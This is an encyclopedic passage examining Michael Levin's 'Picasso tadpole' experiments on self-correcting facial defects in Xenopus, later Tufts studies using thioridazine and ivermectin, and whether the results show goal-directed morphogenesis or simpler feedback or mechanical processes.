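# Levin's "Picasso tadpoles" as evidence of goal-directed morphogenesis

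## The 2012 experiment on tadpoles with misplaced facial organs

"Picasso tadpole" is the biologist Michael Levin's name for a tadpole in which an experimenter has displaced or deformed the eyes, nostrils, jaws or gill arches. In 2012 Levin and two colleagues at Tufts University in Massachusetts, Laura Vandenberg and Dany Adams, reported that such tadpoles largely correct their faces as they grow. Levin has since treated the result as evidence that developing tissues pursue an anatomical goal. It is disputed whether the result shows this or only that growth involves some feedback.

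Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, also at Tufts, returned to the subject in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019). Apart from the 2012 report, *Normalized shape and location of perturbed craniofacial structures in the Xenopus tadpole*, they knew of no study in which a vertebrate's facial deformities had resolved naturally.

### The normal face, before and during metamorphosis

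The tadpoles were *Xenopus laevis*, a southern African frog that laboratories have long used to study development. Biologists time its growth by the Nieuwkoop and Faber (NF) table, which divides development from fertilised egg to froglet into 66 numbered stages. Because the speed of development depends on water temperature (Zahn, James-Zorn and colleagues, 2022, *Normal Table of Xenopus development*), the stages are defined by anatomy rather than age in days.

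A tadpole's facial skeleton is made of cartilage and takes shape early. Rose (2023), in *The cellular basis of cartilage growth and shape change*, found that the lower jaw, the hyoid cartilage behind it and the branchial arches (the cartilages that support the gills) already had a recognisable larval form about a day after hatching. Over the next five to eight weeks of feeding and growth, the cartilages become four or five times longer, while their shapes change gradually and only slightly. Pinet and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Rose's group in which healthy tadpoles' facial cartilages also became more alike before metamorphosis.

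Thyroid hormone drives metamorphosis. According to *Retinoid-X receptor agonists increase thyroid hormone competence in lower jaw remodeling*, the jaw begins to change visibly at NF stage 59, about 45 days after fertilisation under ideal rearing conditions. Over the next five to eight days, by Rose's account, the three cartilages stop growing and change shape. The lower jaw lengthens, thins and changes from a bow shape to a U. The hyoid cartilage shrinks from a block to a cylinder, and the body resorbs the branchial arches completely. Slater, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Cranial Osteogenesis and Suture Morphology in Xenopus laevis*, followed the same transformation in the external shape of the head and in the skull. A bulbous head with eyes at the sides becomes a compact triangular one with eyes further forward, and bone replaces most of the cartilage.

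A normal tadpole face is therefore quite different from a normal frog face, and anyone who reports that a malformed tadpole "became normal" needs to specify which one it reached. The branchial arches are the clearest example, since a frog has none. A tadpole that straightens a crooked arch has restored a larval structure that its body will dismantle a few weeks later.

### Fixed movements and corrected movements

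The 2012 paper bears on an old question about morphogenesis, the process by which cells build the shape of a body or organ. Each group of cells might follow a hardwired program, making a set sequence of movements wherever it starts, or its movements might depend on how far the structure is from where it belongs.

Suppose a nostril should start at position *x* but sits at *x* + *e*, where *e* is the error, and normal growth moves a nostril a distance *d*. Under a hardwired program, the misplaced nostril also moves *d* and finishes at *x* + *d* + *e*, so the error is unchanged. Under a correcting process, it moves *d* − *ke*, where *k* is a fraction between 0 and 1, which reduces the error to (1 − *k*)*e*. If the correction repeats, the error shrinks towards zero. So if a correcting process is at work, misplaced organs should move differently from normal ones, and the difference should be in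 the direction of the normal position.

Growth alone can make a face look much more normal. If the head becomes four or five times longer while a nostril stays the same fraction of a millimetre out of place, the error relative to the head falls to a quarter or a fifth, although nothing has corrected it. This does not happen if the misplacement grows in proportion to the head. A photograph of an improved face is therefore weaker evidence of correction than it seems, and the paths the organs took matter more than their positions before and after.

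The algebra also doesn't determine what produces the term *ke*. Feedback from a sensor would produce it, but so would elastic tissue that pulls a displaced part back without any sensor.

### Disturbing half a face

The method for producing the defects came from earlier work in the same laboratory. The H⁺-V-ATPase, a protein that uses the cell's chemical fuel to pump protons across membranes, affects both acidity (pH) and the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. Vandenberg, Morrie and Adams (2011), in *V-ATPase-dependent ectodermal voltage and pH regionalization are required for craniofacial morphogenesis*, stained *Xenopus* embryos with dyes that indicate voltage and pH, and found that both varied from region to region in the ectoderm, the embryo's outer layer.

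They described three courses of electrical activity. In the first, a wave of hyperpolarisation (the inside of the cells becoming more negative) crosses the embryo at the gastrula stage, when its basic layers are forming. In the second, patterns appear that match the folds of the developing face and the regions where head-patterning genes are active. In the third, small hyperpolarised patches form in various places, spread and vanish. Blocking the pump disturbed the second set of patterns and changed where seven genes were active, and the tadpoles grew malformed faces.

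Two of those genes help explain why the damage was so varied. Embryologists use *sox9* as a marker of the cranial neural crest, the migrating cells that form nearly all of the jaw and gill skeleton, and *pax6* as a marker of the developing eye. Disturbing the pump early can therefore affect both cartilage and eyes in the same animal.

In the 2012 experiment, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disrupted the pump in half of the embryo. A frog egg's first division separates the future left and right halves of the body, so they injected mRNA, the working copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein, into one of the two cells. The protein interfered with the pump in that cell's descendants, which upset their membrane voltage, pH and gene activity, and the tadpole developed facial defects on that side. The other side grew more or less normally, so the researchers could compare the two sides of the same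 head.

Injected mRNA does not alter the genome, and cells eventually break it down, so the tadpoles were recovering from a past disturbance rather than resisting a continuing one. Each animal also kept half a normal face, so a one-sided injection cannot show whether recovery depends on the healthy side.

The experiment also used the pump only to create the defects. The 2011 study gives good reason to think that voltage or pH helps lay out the face initially, but it doesn't show that voltage guides the correction weeks later. Hormones, mechanical tension or something else could guide that correction.

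### Thirty-two landmarks

Embryologists had seen embryos compensate for disturbances before. Vandenberg and her co-authors wanted to measure how a face does this over time. They photographed the tadpoles at intervals over several months and marked 32 landmarks on the upper and lower surfaces of the head, covering the jaws, branchial arches, eyes, nostrils and ear capsules.

This is geometric morphometrics, the statistical comparison of shapes by the positions of marked points. The usual first step is to shift, rotate and rescale every set of points until they overlap as closely as possible. This removes differences in size and in the angle of the photograph, leaving only shape. Some such step is unavoidable with animals that grow several-fold, but it introduces the growth problem described above, because an error that stays the same size while the animal grows looks smaller after rescaling.

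The researchers then used canonical variate analysis. Thirty-two landmarks in flat photographs give 64 coordinates for each animal, too many to compare by eye. The analysis finds a weighted sum of those coordinates that separates the groups as much as possible relative to the variation within them. It chooses the weights *a* that maximise the ratio *aᵀBa* / *aᵀWa*, where *B* is the variation between the groups' averages and *W* is the variation within the groups. Each animal is then a dot on a plot whose axes are one or two such sums. If malformed and normal tadpoles form separate clouds when young and overlapping clouds when older, the treated faces have become hard to tell from normal ones.

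The method will find some separation between groups by chance if there are many measurements and few animals, because it starts from the group labels and looks for whatever separates them. This matters little for the young tadpoles, whose malformations were obvious. The later overlap is harder to interpret, because small groups can overlap when there are too few animals to show a real difference, and a group whose members are abnormal in different directions can still have a normal average. The strength of the overlap as evidence depends on the numbers of treated and control animals, which neither the paper's abstract nor the announcement from Tufts gives.

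### Which organs recovered

The jaws and branchial arches did best. Both their shapes and their relative positions moved towards normal over the first few months of tadpole life, and the authors describe them as corrected. Eyes and nostrils also improved, but less reliably, and they did not fully reach their expected shape and position. Pinet and colleagues, summarising the experiment, write that "some" of the defects normalised, which is a fair word for it. (Some other facial defects do not correct at all: Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that those caused by the drug ivermectin persist or get worse.)

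Vandenberg, Adams and Levin compared how structures at the front of the head moved in treated and normal tadpoles, and found that misplaced structures moved significantly differently along both the head-to-tail and left-right axes. If development moved each structure by a fixed displacement, the movement would be the same from any starting point, so this result counts against that explanation in a way that improved appearance alone could not. Unusual movement would prove little by itself, since damaged tissue may grow oddly, but the faces were also becoming more normal, as expected from a correcting process.

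The 2012 result concerns only the front of the face in animals with one kind of injury. It rules out the strictest version of the hardwired program, in which starting position makes no difference. It is fully compatible with a looser version, in which genes specify local rules that happen to pull neighbouring tissues into line.

The change is easiest to see in one animal that the authors photographed repeatedly between days 9 and 23 and again between days 131 and 170. The early pictures show a plainly malformed face, and the abnormality is much less apparent in the late ones. *Retinoid-X receptor agonists* reports that the jaw cartilages are complete 98 hours after fertilisation, so a tadpole's jaw should have formed well before day 9. The change therefore looks like remodelling, in which existing tissue alters its shape or position, and is unlikely to be the delayed formation of new structures.

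The dates are odd, though, because day 131 is nearly nineteen weeks. A tadpole in good conditions becomes a froglet within about ten weeks, after five to eight weeks of growth and about another week of metamorphosis. The paper places the correction within the first few months of tadpole development, so the animals were presumably growing slowly, as *Xenopus* tadpoles in cool or crowded water often do. One therefore cannot use the standard timetable to convert the days into stages. The pictures also leave a gap of more than three months, and the face could have improved at any point in it.

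### From tadpole to frog

When Tufts announced the work, Vandenberg said that the tadpoles' faces looked normal long before metamorphosis. Pinet and colleagues, summarising the paper, likewise wrote that the shape measurements confirmed that the defects normalised before metamorphosis began. The timing matters because metamorphosis rebuilds the head anyway. If the faces had improved only then, the obvious explanation would have been that this general rebuilding had removed the defects along with the rest of the larval face.

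It is much less clear what the animals looked like as frogs. The abstract and the Tufts announcement are about tadpoles, and neither gives the number of animals followed through metamorphosis or describes an adult face. Levin later wrote in *Bioelectric networks* that the organs move by novel paths "to achieve a normal frog craniofacial morphology", a stronger claim than the one in the 2012 abstract. Metamorphosis moves the eyes forward and reshapes the jaw, which might remove the remaining errors in the eyes and nostrils or make them worse. Settling this would require the same landmark measurements on froglets that had begun as malformed tadpoles and on normal froglets.

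### The "ping" model

To explain why misplaced organs move differently from normal ones, the authors proposed that facial structures can measure their own positions. In their model, an organizing centre somewhere in the head serves as a reference point. Each structure exchanges signals with the centre, which the authors compare to pings, to obtain its distance and angle from it. If these are wrong for that organ, its cells move or remodel until both are correct, and then stop.

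The model accounts for movement in two dimensions. A distance alone would place an eye anywhere on a circle around the reference point, and the angle specifies where on that circle. The model also explains why an organ that starts in an unusual position would take an unusual path and still slow down at the usual place.

The experiment did not test this proposal, however. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin measured organ positions in photographs. They did not detect a ping, locate the organizing centre, or show that cells store a value for the proper distance and angle. The landmark data also do not favour pings over simpler mechanisms. For example, the same tracks could result if each structure responded only to its immediate neighbours, or if the growing cartilages pushed and pulled one another towards a stable fit.

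Experiments could distinguish these explanations. If there is a single reference point, moving or removing it should misplace several organs, including some that started in the right place. If neighbouring organs adjust to one another, the damage should stay near the site of the operation. If the process depends on a particular signal, blocking that signal after the defects have formed should leave the face crooked.

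## Later experiments on which facial defects correct themselves

The 2012 experiment caused defects in only one way, so the recovery might have been specific to that method. Pinet and colleagues in Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory at Tufts caused defects in four other ways and then tried to block the recovery.

### Four other ways to malform a face

Three of the treatments were chemicals in the water: thioridazine, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors; ICI 118,551, which acts on an adrenaline receptor; and ethanol, which interferes with the embryo's use of vitamin A. The embryos were exposed between about NF stages 13 and 26, when neural crest cells form and begin to migrate.

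The fourth treatment was a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that stops cells from making a particular protein. It targeted MLTK, which embryos need to switch on a cartilage gene. The researchers injected it into one cell of the four-cell embryo, which mostly confined the damage to half of the head.

Each treatment produced distinctive facial defects. Tadpoles treated with thioridazine had rectangular heads, small branchial arches and malformed mouths, often with misshapen eyes. Those treated with ICI had small, trapezoidal heads and hardly any mouth region. Ethanol mainly made the head smaller, and the morpholino reduced the cartilage and shrank the eye on the injected side.

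Pinet and colleagues compared tadpoles at NF stage 45, when feeding starts, with tadpoles at stage 49 or 50, which they reach about a week later in warm water, long before metamorphosis. This timing is much more precise than that of the 2012 photographs.

### Faces at stages 45 and 49

The researchers tracked the outside of the face by measuring each eye's length-to-width ratio and the angles of the nostrils and mouth corners from the midline. They measured 76 tadpoles treated with thioridazine, 60 with ethanol and 62 with morpholino, along with 120 controls.

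The thioridazine group improved most. Its nostril angles differed from the control average by more than 10° at stage 45 and by less than 3° at stage 49. The average error in eye ratio fell from 0.20 to 0.07 on the left and from 0.17 to 0.06 on the right, and the mouth corners became statistically indistinguishable from normal.

Measuring angles doesn't completely remove the growth problem, because a misplacement of fixed size makes a smaller angle in a bigger head. But growth alone could explain the nostril result only if the head more than tripled in length during these few stages, out of a four- or fivefold growth over the whole larval period. Growth may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

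The morpholino results were more mixed. The affected eye regained a normal shape but stayed small. The angle of the mouth corner became more normal on the uninjected side and less normal on the injected side. Even in the thioridazine group, a tadpole with two misshapen eyes could correct one and not the other.

The researchers also stained the cartilage of other tadpoles and scored it as normal, moderately malformed or severely malformed. No more than 10% of controls were malformed at any stage.

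| Treatment | What the figure counts | NF stage 45 | NF stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed | 24% | 12% |
| Morpholino | Malformed | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed or missing | 90–98% | 90–98% |

Staining requires killing the tadpole, so these percentages compare different animals at each stage. They would also fall if the worst-affected tadpoles died early. Early deaths are unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for thioridazine, because photographs tracking individual live animals showed that most tadpoles with initially abnormal eyes matched the controls by stage 50.

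Pinet and colleagues concluded from the ICI group that tadpoles at these stages can reshape cartilage but cannot replace missing cartilage. This would explain why the ICI faces stayed as they were. But the researchers scored missing and badly shaped cartilage in the same category, so the percentages alone cannot show that the faces stayed that way because cartilage was missing.

### Normal tadpoles also become more alike

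Some convergence happens without injury. Rose, Murawinski and Horne (2015) measured the jaw, hyoid and branchial cartilages of *Xenopus* and found that the variation in shape between tadpoles decreased as they grew. If every cartilage had simply enlarged in proportion, this variation would have stayed the same. Rose and colleagues took the decrease as support for mechanisms that regulate the shape of these cartilages.

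Suppose that ordinary growth halves every tadpole's deviation from the average, so that *k* in the earlier formula is ½. A treated tadpole whose nostril starts 10° out will then end 5° out, with no special response to injury. Relative to the normal range, it will be as abnormal as before, because that range has halved too. To show that malformed tadpoles do something extra, researchers would have to find a larger *k* in them than in the controls. Pinet and colleagues propose that malformed tadpoles remodel more vigorously than normal ones, but they base this on gene activity, not on a comparison of *k*.

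The narrowing also makes statistical tests harder to interpret. The nostrils of the ethanol and morpholino groups were never more than 5° from normal. On the left side, they did not differ significantly from controls at stage 45 but did at stage 49. The difference became significant because the scatter within the groups had shrunk, not because the faces had become more crooked.

Normal tadpoles plausibly benefit from converging. Rose, in *The importance of cartilage to amphibian development and evolution* (2014), suggests that if cartilages grow without changing shape, each will reach metamorphosis in a fixed form, which may help the rebuilding to work. If so, tadpoles may correct experimental injuries with a mechanism that evolved to handle much smaller, everyday variation.

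### Hormones and enzymes

Thyroid hormone would have been an unlikely way to restore a tadpole's face, although its role in metamorphosis made it the obvious candidate. Rose reports that when experimenters give the hormone to tadpoles at stage 46, the lower jaw becomes straighter and stops lengthening.

Pinet and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first gave normal tadpoles a low dose of thyroid hormone to see what a mild early metamorphosis looks like. By stage 49, two genes associated with metamorphosis had become more active and the limb buds were growing faster. The malformed tadpoles did not show this pattern. The activity of one of the genes rose about threefold in the thioridazine and ICI groups at stage 49, but the rise was not statistically significant and had gone by stage 50. The researchers then used methimazole, a drug that prevents the body from making thyroid hormone,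 from stage 45 to stage 50. The tadpoles' faces still corrected themselves, although the morpholino group was too small for a statistical test. These results make early metamorphosis an unlikely explanation.

To look for other candidates, they compared gene activity in the heads of thioridazine and normal tadpoles. Activity differed in 101 genes at stage 45 and 135 at stage 47. One was the gene for the hormone prolactin, which in a separate measurement of brain tissue was three times as active as normal at stage 45 and five times as active at stage 47. Prolactin is a reasonable candidate because, in cultured *Xenopus* cells, it regulates *mmp1* and *mmp13*, two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells.

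However, dopamine normally keeps prolactin low, and thioridazine blocks dopamine receptors. The drug might therefore raise prolactin whether or not there is a defect to correct, although the effect would have to outlast the exposure, which ended at stage 26.

The researchers next gave tadpoles pergolide, a drug that mimics dopamine and should lower prolactin, while their faces were correcting themselves. In tadpoles treated with thioridazine, the nostrils no longer returned to their normal angle, but the eyes still recovered their shape. This is the closest anyone has come to the test described above, in which a signal is blocked after the defects have formed.

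The result is hard to interpret because pergolide also put the nostrils of normal tadpoles at abnormal angles. Pinet and colleagues take this to mean that dopamine or prolactin signalling both maintains a normal face and helps to correct an abnormal one. But pergolide might simply push nostrils out of place in any tadpole, whether or not its face started out abnormal. Giving prolactin together with pergolide would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment does show that eyes can recover when nostrils do not, so the two probably don't depend on exactly the same signals.

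At stage 49, the enzyme genes *mmp1* and *mmp13* were more active than normal in the thioridazine and ethanol tadpoles, which improved, but also in the ICI tadpoles, which didn't. Tadpoles may need these enzymes to reshape cartilage, but high activity of the genes is evidently not enough to produce a normal face.

### Defects that persist or get worse

The ivermectin defects mentioned earlier show that tadpoles cannot correct every facial defect, even when the parts are present. The ICI result had left this question open. Jones and colleagues, also in McLaughlin's laboratory, exposed embryos to either thioridazine or the antiparasitic drug ivermectin and compared the two groups at the start and end of the same period.

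The hyoid cartilage gives the most informative comparison. At stage 45, its angle was similarly abnormal in the thioridazine and ivermectin tadpoles. By stage 49, it was normal in the thioridazine tadpoles but had worsened in the ivermectin tadpoles. So the size of the initial error, at least by this measure, does not determine whether a tadpole will correct it.

Other parts of the face followed a similar pattern. The front of the lower jaw was too narrow in both groups. It widened almost to normal after thioridazine but got worse in every ivermectin tadpole. The eyes of ivermectin tadpoles had a normal shape at stage 45 and became abnormal by stage 49, so this defect appeared while other tadpoles were correcting theirs.

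The researchers also stained the muscles, which the earlier studies had not examined. In the thioridazine group, one of the main jaw muscles returned to normal, and the muscle along the hyoid cartilage largely did too, even though the inner length of that cartilage was still abnormal. Muscle and cartilage in the same part of the head can therefore recover to different degrees, and muscle generally recovered better. The ivermectin tadpoles' muscles stayed abnormal or got worse.

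Ivermectin tadpoles also had too few nerves, with two of the cranial nerves missing at stage 45, while thioridazine tadpoles had too many nerve branches in a disorderly arrangement. Jones and colleagues suggest that nerves may take part in the correction. The evidence for this is mixed, because the nerves of the ivermectin tadpoles partly recovered while their faces did not. When scored by eye, nearly half of the thioridazine tadpoles had returned to normal by stage 49, but a computer measurement of the images found no trend towards normal.

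Ivermectin and thioridazine also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. They act on different targets, and ivermectin may not act through the neural crest. Ivermectin also made the tadpoles move less. Rose notes that a *Xenopus* tadpole normally works its jaw and hyoid almost continually to pump water. A face that moves less may grow differently for mechanical reasons, but nobody has tested this explanation.

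Gene activity fitted the proposed role for prolactin only loosely. At stage 48, Jones and colleagues found slightly more prolactin activity and much more *mmp1* activity in thioridazine tadpoles than in ivermectin tadpoles. They report the *mmp1* increase as 17.4 on a log2 scale, which would be a rise of more than 170,000-fold. The figure may instead be a 17-fold increase. It comes from three pooled samples of ten tadpoles each. None of the other changes in the enzyme genes passed the paper's threshold for biological significance.

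Tadpoles may also be unable to correct defects caused by lasting genetic damage. *Unilateral loss of recql4 function in Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2025) describes tadpoles with this gene disabled on one side of the body. While bone was forming, the hyoid cartilage was smaller on that side in 71% of them. The study was not about correction and does not report whether the cartilage had been worse earlier. The genetic damage was still present in these animals, whereas the chemicals in the Tufts experiments acted for a limited time.

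### How well the results have held up

The recovery after thioridazine is the best-supported result, since McLaughlin's laboratory has reported it in both papers. The 2019 facial measurements came from three to six separate batches. The 2025 study is weaker because it gives the number of independent repeats as one, although each measurement of the face and cartilage comes from 24 to 30 tadpoles per group, and each measurement of muscle from 15 to 25.

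Jones and colleagues also count a structure as corrected once it no longer differs significantly from the controls, and as partly corrected if the difference becomes less significant. With groups this small, a moderate defect could be counted as corrected. This problem doesn't affect the ivermectin defects that got worse.

No laboratory outside Tufts appears to have repeated any of these experiments, and no further study seems to have come out in 2026. McLaughlin's group is not entirely separate from Levin's, since Levin co-authored a poster on the ivermectin comparison, *The Characterization of Remodeling and Non-Remodeling Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis* (Fonticella, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The best independent support is the finding by Rose and colleagues that normal tadpoles become more alike, but it concerns much smaller deviations.

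### How a tadpole might detect a defect

The defects do correct themselves, but often incompletely. Correction depends on what caused the defect, and it can differ between two eyes in the same head or between a muscle and the cartilage beside it. A hormone alone does not easily explain this unevenness, because a hormone circulating in the blood reaches both eyes. A hormone could still permit remodelling while something local determines its direction.

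Older transplant experiments give some support to a local explanation. Embryologists moved neural crest cells between frog and salamander embryos, and between duck and quail embryos, into the corresponding place in the host. According to Rose, the cells still built cartilages with the donor's typical shape and size. Frog cells even made a small jaw cartilage that salamanders lack. Much of the information about a cartilage's shape therefore seems to be in the cells that build it, though its orientation depends partly on signals from surrounding tissue. These experiments also studied how cartilage first forms, which may differ from how it is corrected.

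In his later work Rose argues that the regulation of shape during growth is also intrinsic to cartilage, and separate from the process that first shapes it. He suggests mechanical forces between cells and electrical signals as possible mechanisms. Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 study measured these forces or signals in tadpoles whose faces were correcting themselves, and neither identified how cells detect that a structure is the wrong shape. Jones and colleagues plan to alter nerve activity in tadpoles that would otherwise recover, which would at least test whether the nerves are involved.

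## Levin's argument that the tissues pursue a goal

Levin's argument does not depend on knowing how cells detect a defect. It starts from the observation that faces reach much the same form from different beginnings. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, makes the case most fully. He shortens the title to TAME, which is also his name for a framework for deciding by experiment how much agency to attribute to an animal, a tissue or a machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

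1. Experimenters make tadpoles whose facial organs are in abnormal places.
2. The organs move along abnormal paths and stop when they reach their places in a correct face.
3. A fixed set of movements could not produce this result, because each organ would keep its initial error.
4. So the genome must specify cells that run a feedback loop, comparing the face with a stored target and acting to reduce the difference.
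5. A loop of this kind is the simplest case of having a goal.

The 2012 measurements are good evidence that the tissues do not simply make fixed movements. Levin's argument is much weaker where he infers a stored target from feedback, and whether the feedback loop has a goal depends partly on how one defines "goal".

### What counts as a goal

Levin uses "goal" in the sense of cybernetics, the study of control systems. A system pursues a goal if it can reach the same state from different starting points (plasticity) and despite disturbances (persistence). This definition builds on earlier writers, including the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Levin adds that such a system uses energy to reach the state and needs mechanisms to measure its current state, store a setpoint and reduce the difference between them.

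Levin describes the process as a test-operate-exit loop. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram introduced a version of this idea in 1960, using the example of hammering a nail. A person checks whether the nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, and repeats until it is. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* applies the loop to salamanders, which can regrow a leg after losing any length of it and stop when the leg is complete. A fixed amount of growth would restore the right length only if the leg were cut at one particular position.

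Levin also says that morphogenesis passes William James's test for a minimal mind, "fixed ends with varying means". James, a psychologist and philosopher, illustrated the idea in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet but press against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo looks for another way to reach Juliet if a wall separates them. The filings can reach the magnet from many starting positions, so reaching the same end from different starts isn't enough to pass James's test. The tadpoles' organs also started from unusual positions, but nobody has placed a barrier in an organ's path to see whether it finds another route.

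Levin's example of newt kidneys fits James's phrase better than the tadpole does, because the kidney cells use different kinds of means, while in the tadpole only the paths are known to differ. A normal kidney tubule is a ring of eight to ten cells in cross-section, which form it by coordinating with one another. When experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer of them make a tubule of the same size. When the cells are huge, a single cell forms the tube by bending its internal skeleton to wrap around itself.

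### Prediction and control

Levin's rule is to attribute to a system whatever degree of agency lets us predict and control it most efficiently. He doesn't think that definitions can settle how much agency it has. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but supposing that it knows which to do adds nothing to the thermodynamic explanation. By contrast, a trainer can teach a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without understanding its neurons.

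Levin arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability". One has to alter a clock's parts to change what it does, but one can change a thermostat's setpoint without knowing how the heating works, train an animal with rewards, and persuade a person with reasons. He suggests that morphogenesis may belong near the thermostat on this axis.

By this rule, the case for attributing a goal to the tadpole's face is modest so far. Levin says that the hypothesis of a flexible, goal-reaching process guided the original experiment, which counts in its favour. But no one could have predicted from the hypothesis that tadpoles correct the defects caused by thioridazine but not those caused by ivermectin. Nor has anyone used it to give a tadpole a different face by changing a setpoint, which should be possible if the comparison with a thermostat holds.

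### How the story has changed

In TAME, Levin introduces the experiment by describing how a tadpole's face becomes a frog's. He writes that tadpoles with misplaced organs "tend to turn into largely normal frogs", because the organs keep moving until they reach the correct positions for a frog. The 2012 paper reported a correction towards the normal tadpole face before metamorphosis, but a reader of TAME would naturally conclude that the correction happens during metamorphosis and that the target is the frog's face.

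This affects how much information the tissues would need to store. If a face went directly from a disordered tadpole arrangement to a normal frog arrangement, it would reach a form that no part of the animal yet had. Most of the 2012 tadpoles, by contrast, still had a healthy half of the face as a possible guide.

TAME also describes the organs' starting positions as "scrambled", which, like the name "Picasso tadpole", suggests more disorder than a mostly one-sided defect involves. Levin was using the name by March 2022, when TAME referred to "so-called Picasso Tadpoles" as though the name were already familiar.

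A caption in *Bioelectric networks* presents the tadpoles as evidence that tissues can reach the right form despite obstacles that would trap a less competent system. The 2012 experiment tested abnormal starting positions, but not whether an organ could get around something in its way.

### Feedback or a spring?

Suppose an eye starts 5 units from its normal place. If its movement is fixed, it will still be 5 units off at the end. If feedback removes half the remaining error at each step, the error falls to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.63.

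Now suppose there is no sensor or stored target, and elastic tissue pulls the eye back. In soft tissue that moves slowly, the speed of return is proportional to the remaining error. After time *t*, the error is 5*e*^(−*t*/τ), where τ is larger for tissue that yields more slowly. Measuring the eye's position every 0.69τ again gives errors of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63. Position measurements alone could not distinguish this elastic pull from the feedback loop, so convergence rules out the fixed movement but does not show that there is a stored goal.

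Overshooting would be more informative. If a feedback loop corrects by one and a half times the error, an eye displaced by 5 units moves to −2.5 and then to 1.25. A single elastic strand in slow-moving tissue would not overshoot, although several connected parts relaxing at different speeds could briefly carry one of them past its resting place.

Levin says that the organs sometimes overshoot and "return a bit", citing Pinet and colleagues, but their main text describes no organ doing this. Showing it would take at least three measurements of the same organ, and their main comparison is between group averages at two stages. They also tracked some tadpoles individually, but the changes they describe in those animals are improvements. The nearest result is the mouth corner that became less normal on the injected side of the morpholino tadpoles, but this was a defect getting worse, with no return.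 Until someone publishes measurements of an organ passing its normal position and coming back, overshooting should not count as evidence for a stored target.

Interventions could distinguish the explanations more clearly. If a signal stores the eye's target position, changing the signal should make a normal eye move to a new place and return there when displaced. Disabling the sensor should leave a misplaced eye where it is, even if the surrounding tissue is still elastic and growing. If the tissue were instead pulling the eye like a spring, the eye would still move with the sensor disabled.

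A detour would be harder to explain with a spring. An eye that first moved away from its proper place to get around a piece of cartilage would be acting like Romeo rather than the filings. Levin similarly illustrates intelligence with a dog that has to move away from its goal to get around a fence. But an eye that got stuck behind the cartilage could still have a stored target, since a thermostat has one and cannot make detours.

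The pergolide results could fit either a disabled sensor or a changed setpoint. Disabling a sensor would stop misplaced nostrils from recovering, while changing a setpoint would shift normal ones. The mouth offers weak evidence of a changed setpoint. Pinet and colleagues found that pergolide slightly widened mouth angles by stage 49, both in otherwise normal tadpoles and in those treated with thioridazine. Nobody has tested whether both groups settle at the same new angle, restore it after a disturbance, and return to the old angle once the drug is gone, as they should if pergolide changed a setpoint.

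### Two-headed flatworms

Levin's best evidence for a rewritable setpoint comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In a normal worm, the tissue that should make a head is depolarised (its cells are less negative inside). The cells set their voltages with ion channels and share them with their neighbours through gap junctions.

Experimenters can use a drug that interferes with ion channels to produce a worm that has one head and normal gene activity but is depolarised at both ends. If they then cut the worm, the fragment grows two heads. When they cut the two-headed worms again, in water without the drug, the pieces still grow into two-headed worms, although their genome is normal. A different electrical treatment restores the usual single head.

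This comes close to the setpoint test described above. The experimenters changed what the tissue rebuilds without changing its genes, and the altered voltage pattern was present before any second head grew. An elastic force pulling the worm back to its existing shape would not explain that.

It is less clear how much information the worm stores. Levin interprets the voltage pattern as a memory of what a correct worm should look like, but the pattern might specify only which ends become heads, with local processes building everything else. A simple switch can store that much information, such as the one described by d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³. Here *x* settles at either 1 or −1, and a temporary push can move it from one value to the other, where it stays. Levin reports that some treated worms produce fragments that develop one or two heads at random, as one might expect if the push left them near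 the boundary between the two states.

A two-position switch can't be the whole explanation, however. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces* reports that temporarily disrupting the electrical connections between cells can make a planarian regenerate a head and brain shaped like those of another species. The system would need more than two stable states to account for those heads, though not necessarily a complete map of each worm.

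There is no comparable result for the tadpole face, and in one respect the 2012 experiment had the opposite outcome. A temporary electrical disturbance gave the worms a lasting new form, whereas a temporary disturbance of voltage and pH in the tadpoles produced malformed faces that mostly returned to the normal form. If the face has an electrical setpoint, either the disturbance did not change it or the original pattern recovered in time to guide the correction. The researchers did not measure voltage during the recovery, so we can't tell which happened.

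The lasting ivermectin defects could result from a rewritten target, or equally from damage to whatever normally corrects the face. To show that the target was rewritten, researchers would have to further disturb the face of an ivermectin-treated tadpole and find that it returned to the same abnormal form.

Levin also cites a frog experiment in which changing the voltage of cells that would normally become gut made them form an eye. This shows that voltage can start an organ forming in the wrong place, but not that it stores the position to which a misplaced eye returns.

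### A simulation with a stored target

In *Knowing One's Place* (2015), Karl Friston, Levin and colleagues used a simulation to show how a stored target could organise cells. The simulation was based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a system acts to make its sensations match its predictions. Every simulated cell had the same model of the finished body, which predicted the signals a cell should receive at each location. The cells moved and changed the signals they released until the signals they received matched the predictions, and so assembled into the target pattern.

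In the simplest case, each cell reduces a quantity of the form ½*p*(*s* − *ŝ*)², where *s* is the signal it receives, *ŝ* is the predicted signal, and *p* is the weight given to the error. The simulation shows that cells with a shared target and only local signals could build an ordered body. But the researchers supplied the target, so it can't show that real tissues have one. A spring also reduces a quantity of this form, its elastic energy ½*κx*², where *κ* is its stiffness and *x* its displacement. Even if an active-inference model reproduced the tadpoles' movements exactly, a mechanical model might do so too.

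### Marbles and thermostats

Philosophers have long objected that plasticity and persistence are too easy to satisfy. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a nudge, yet few people would say it has a goal.

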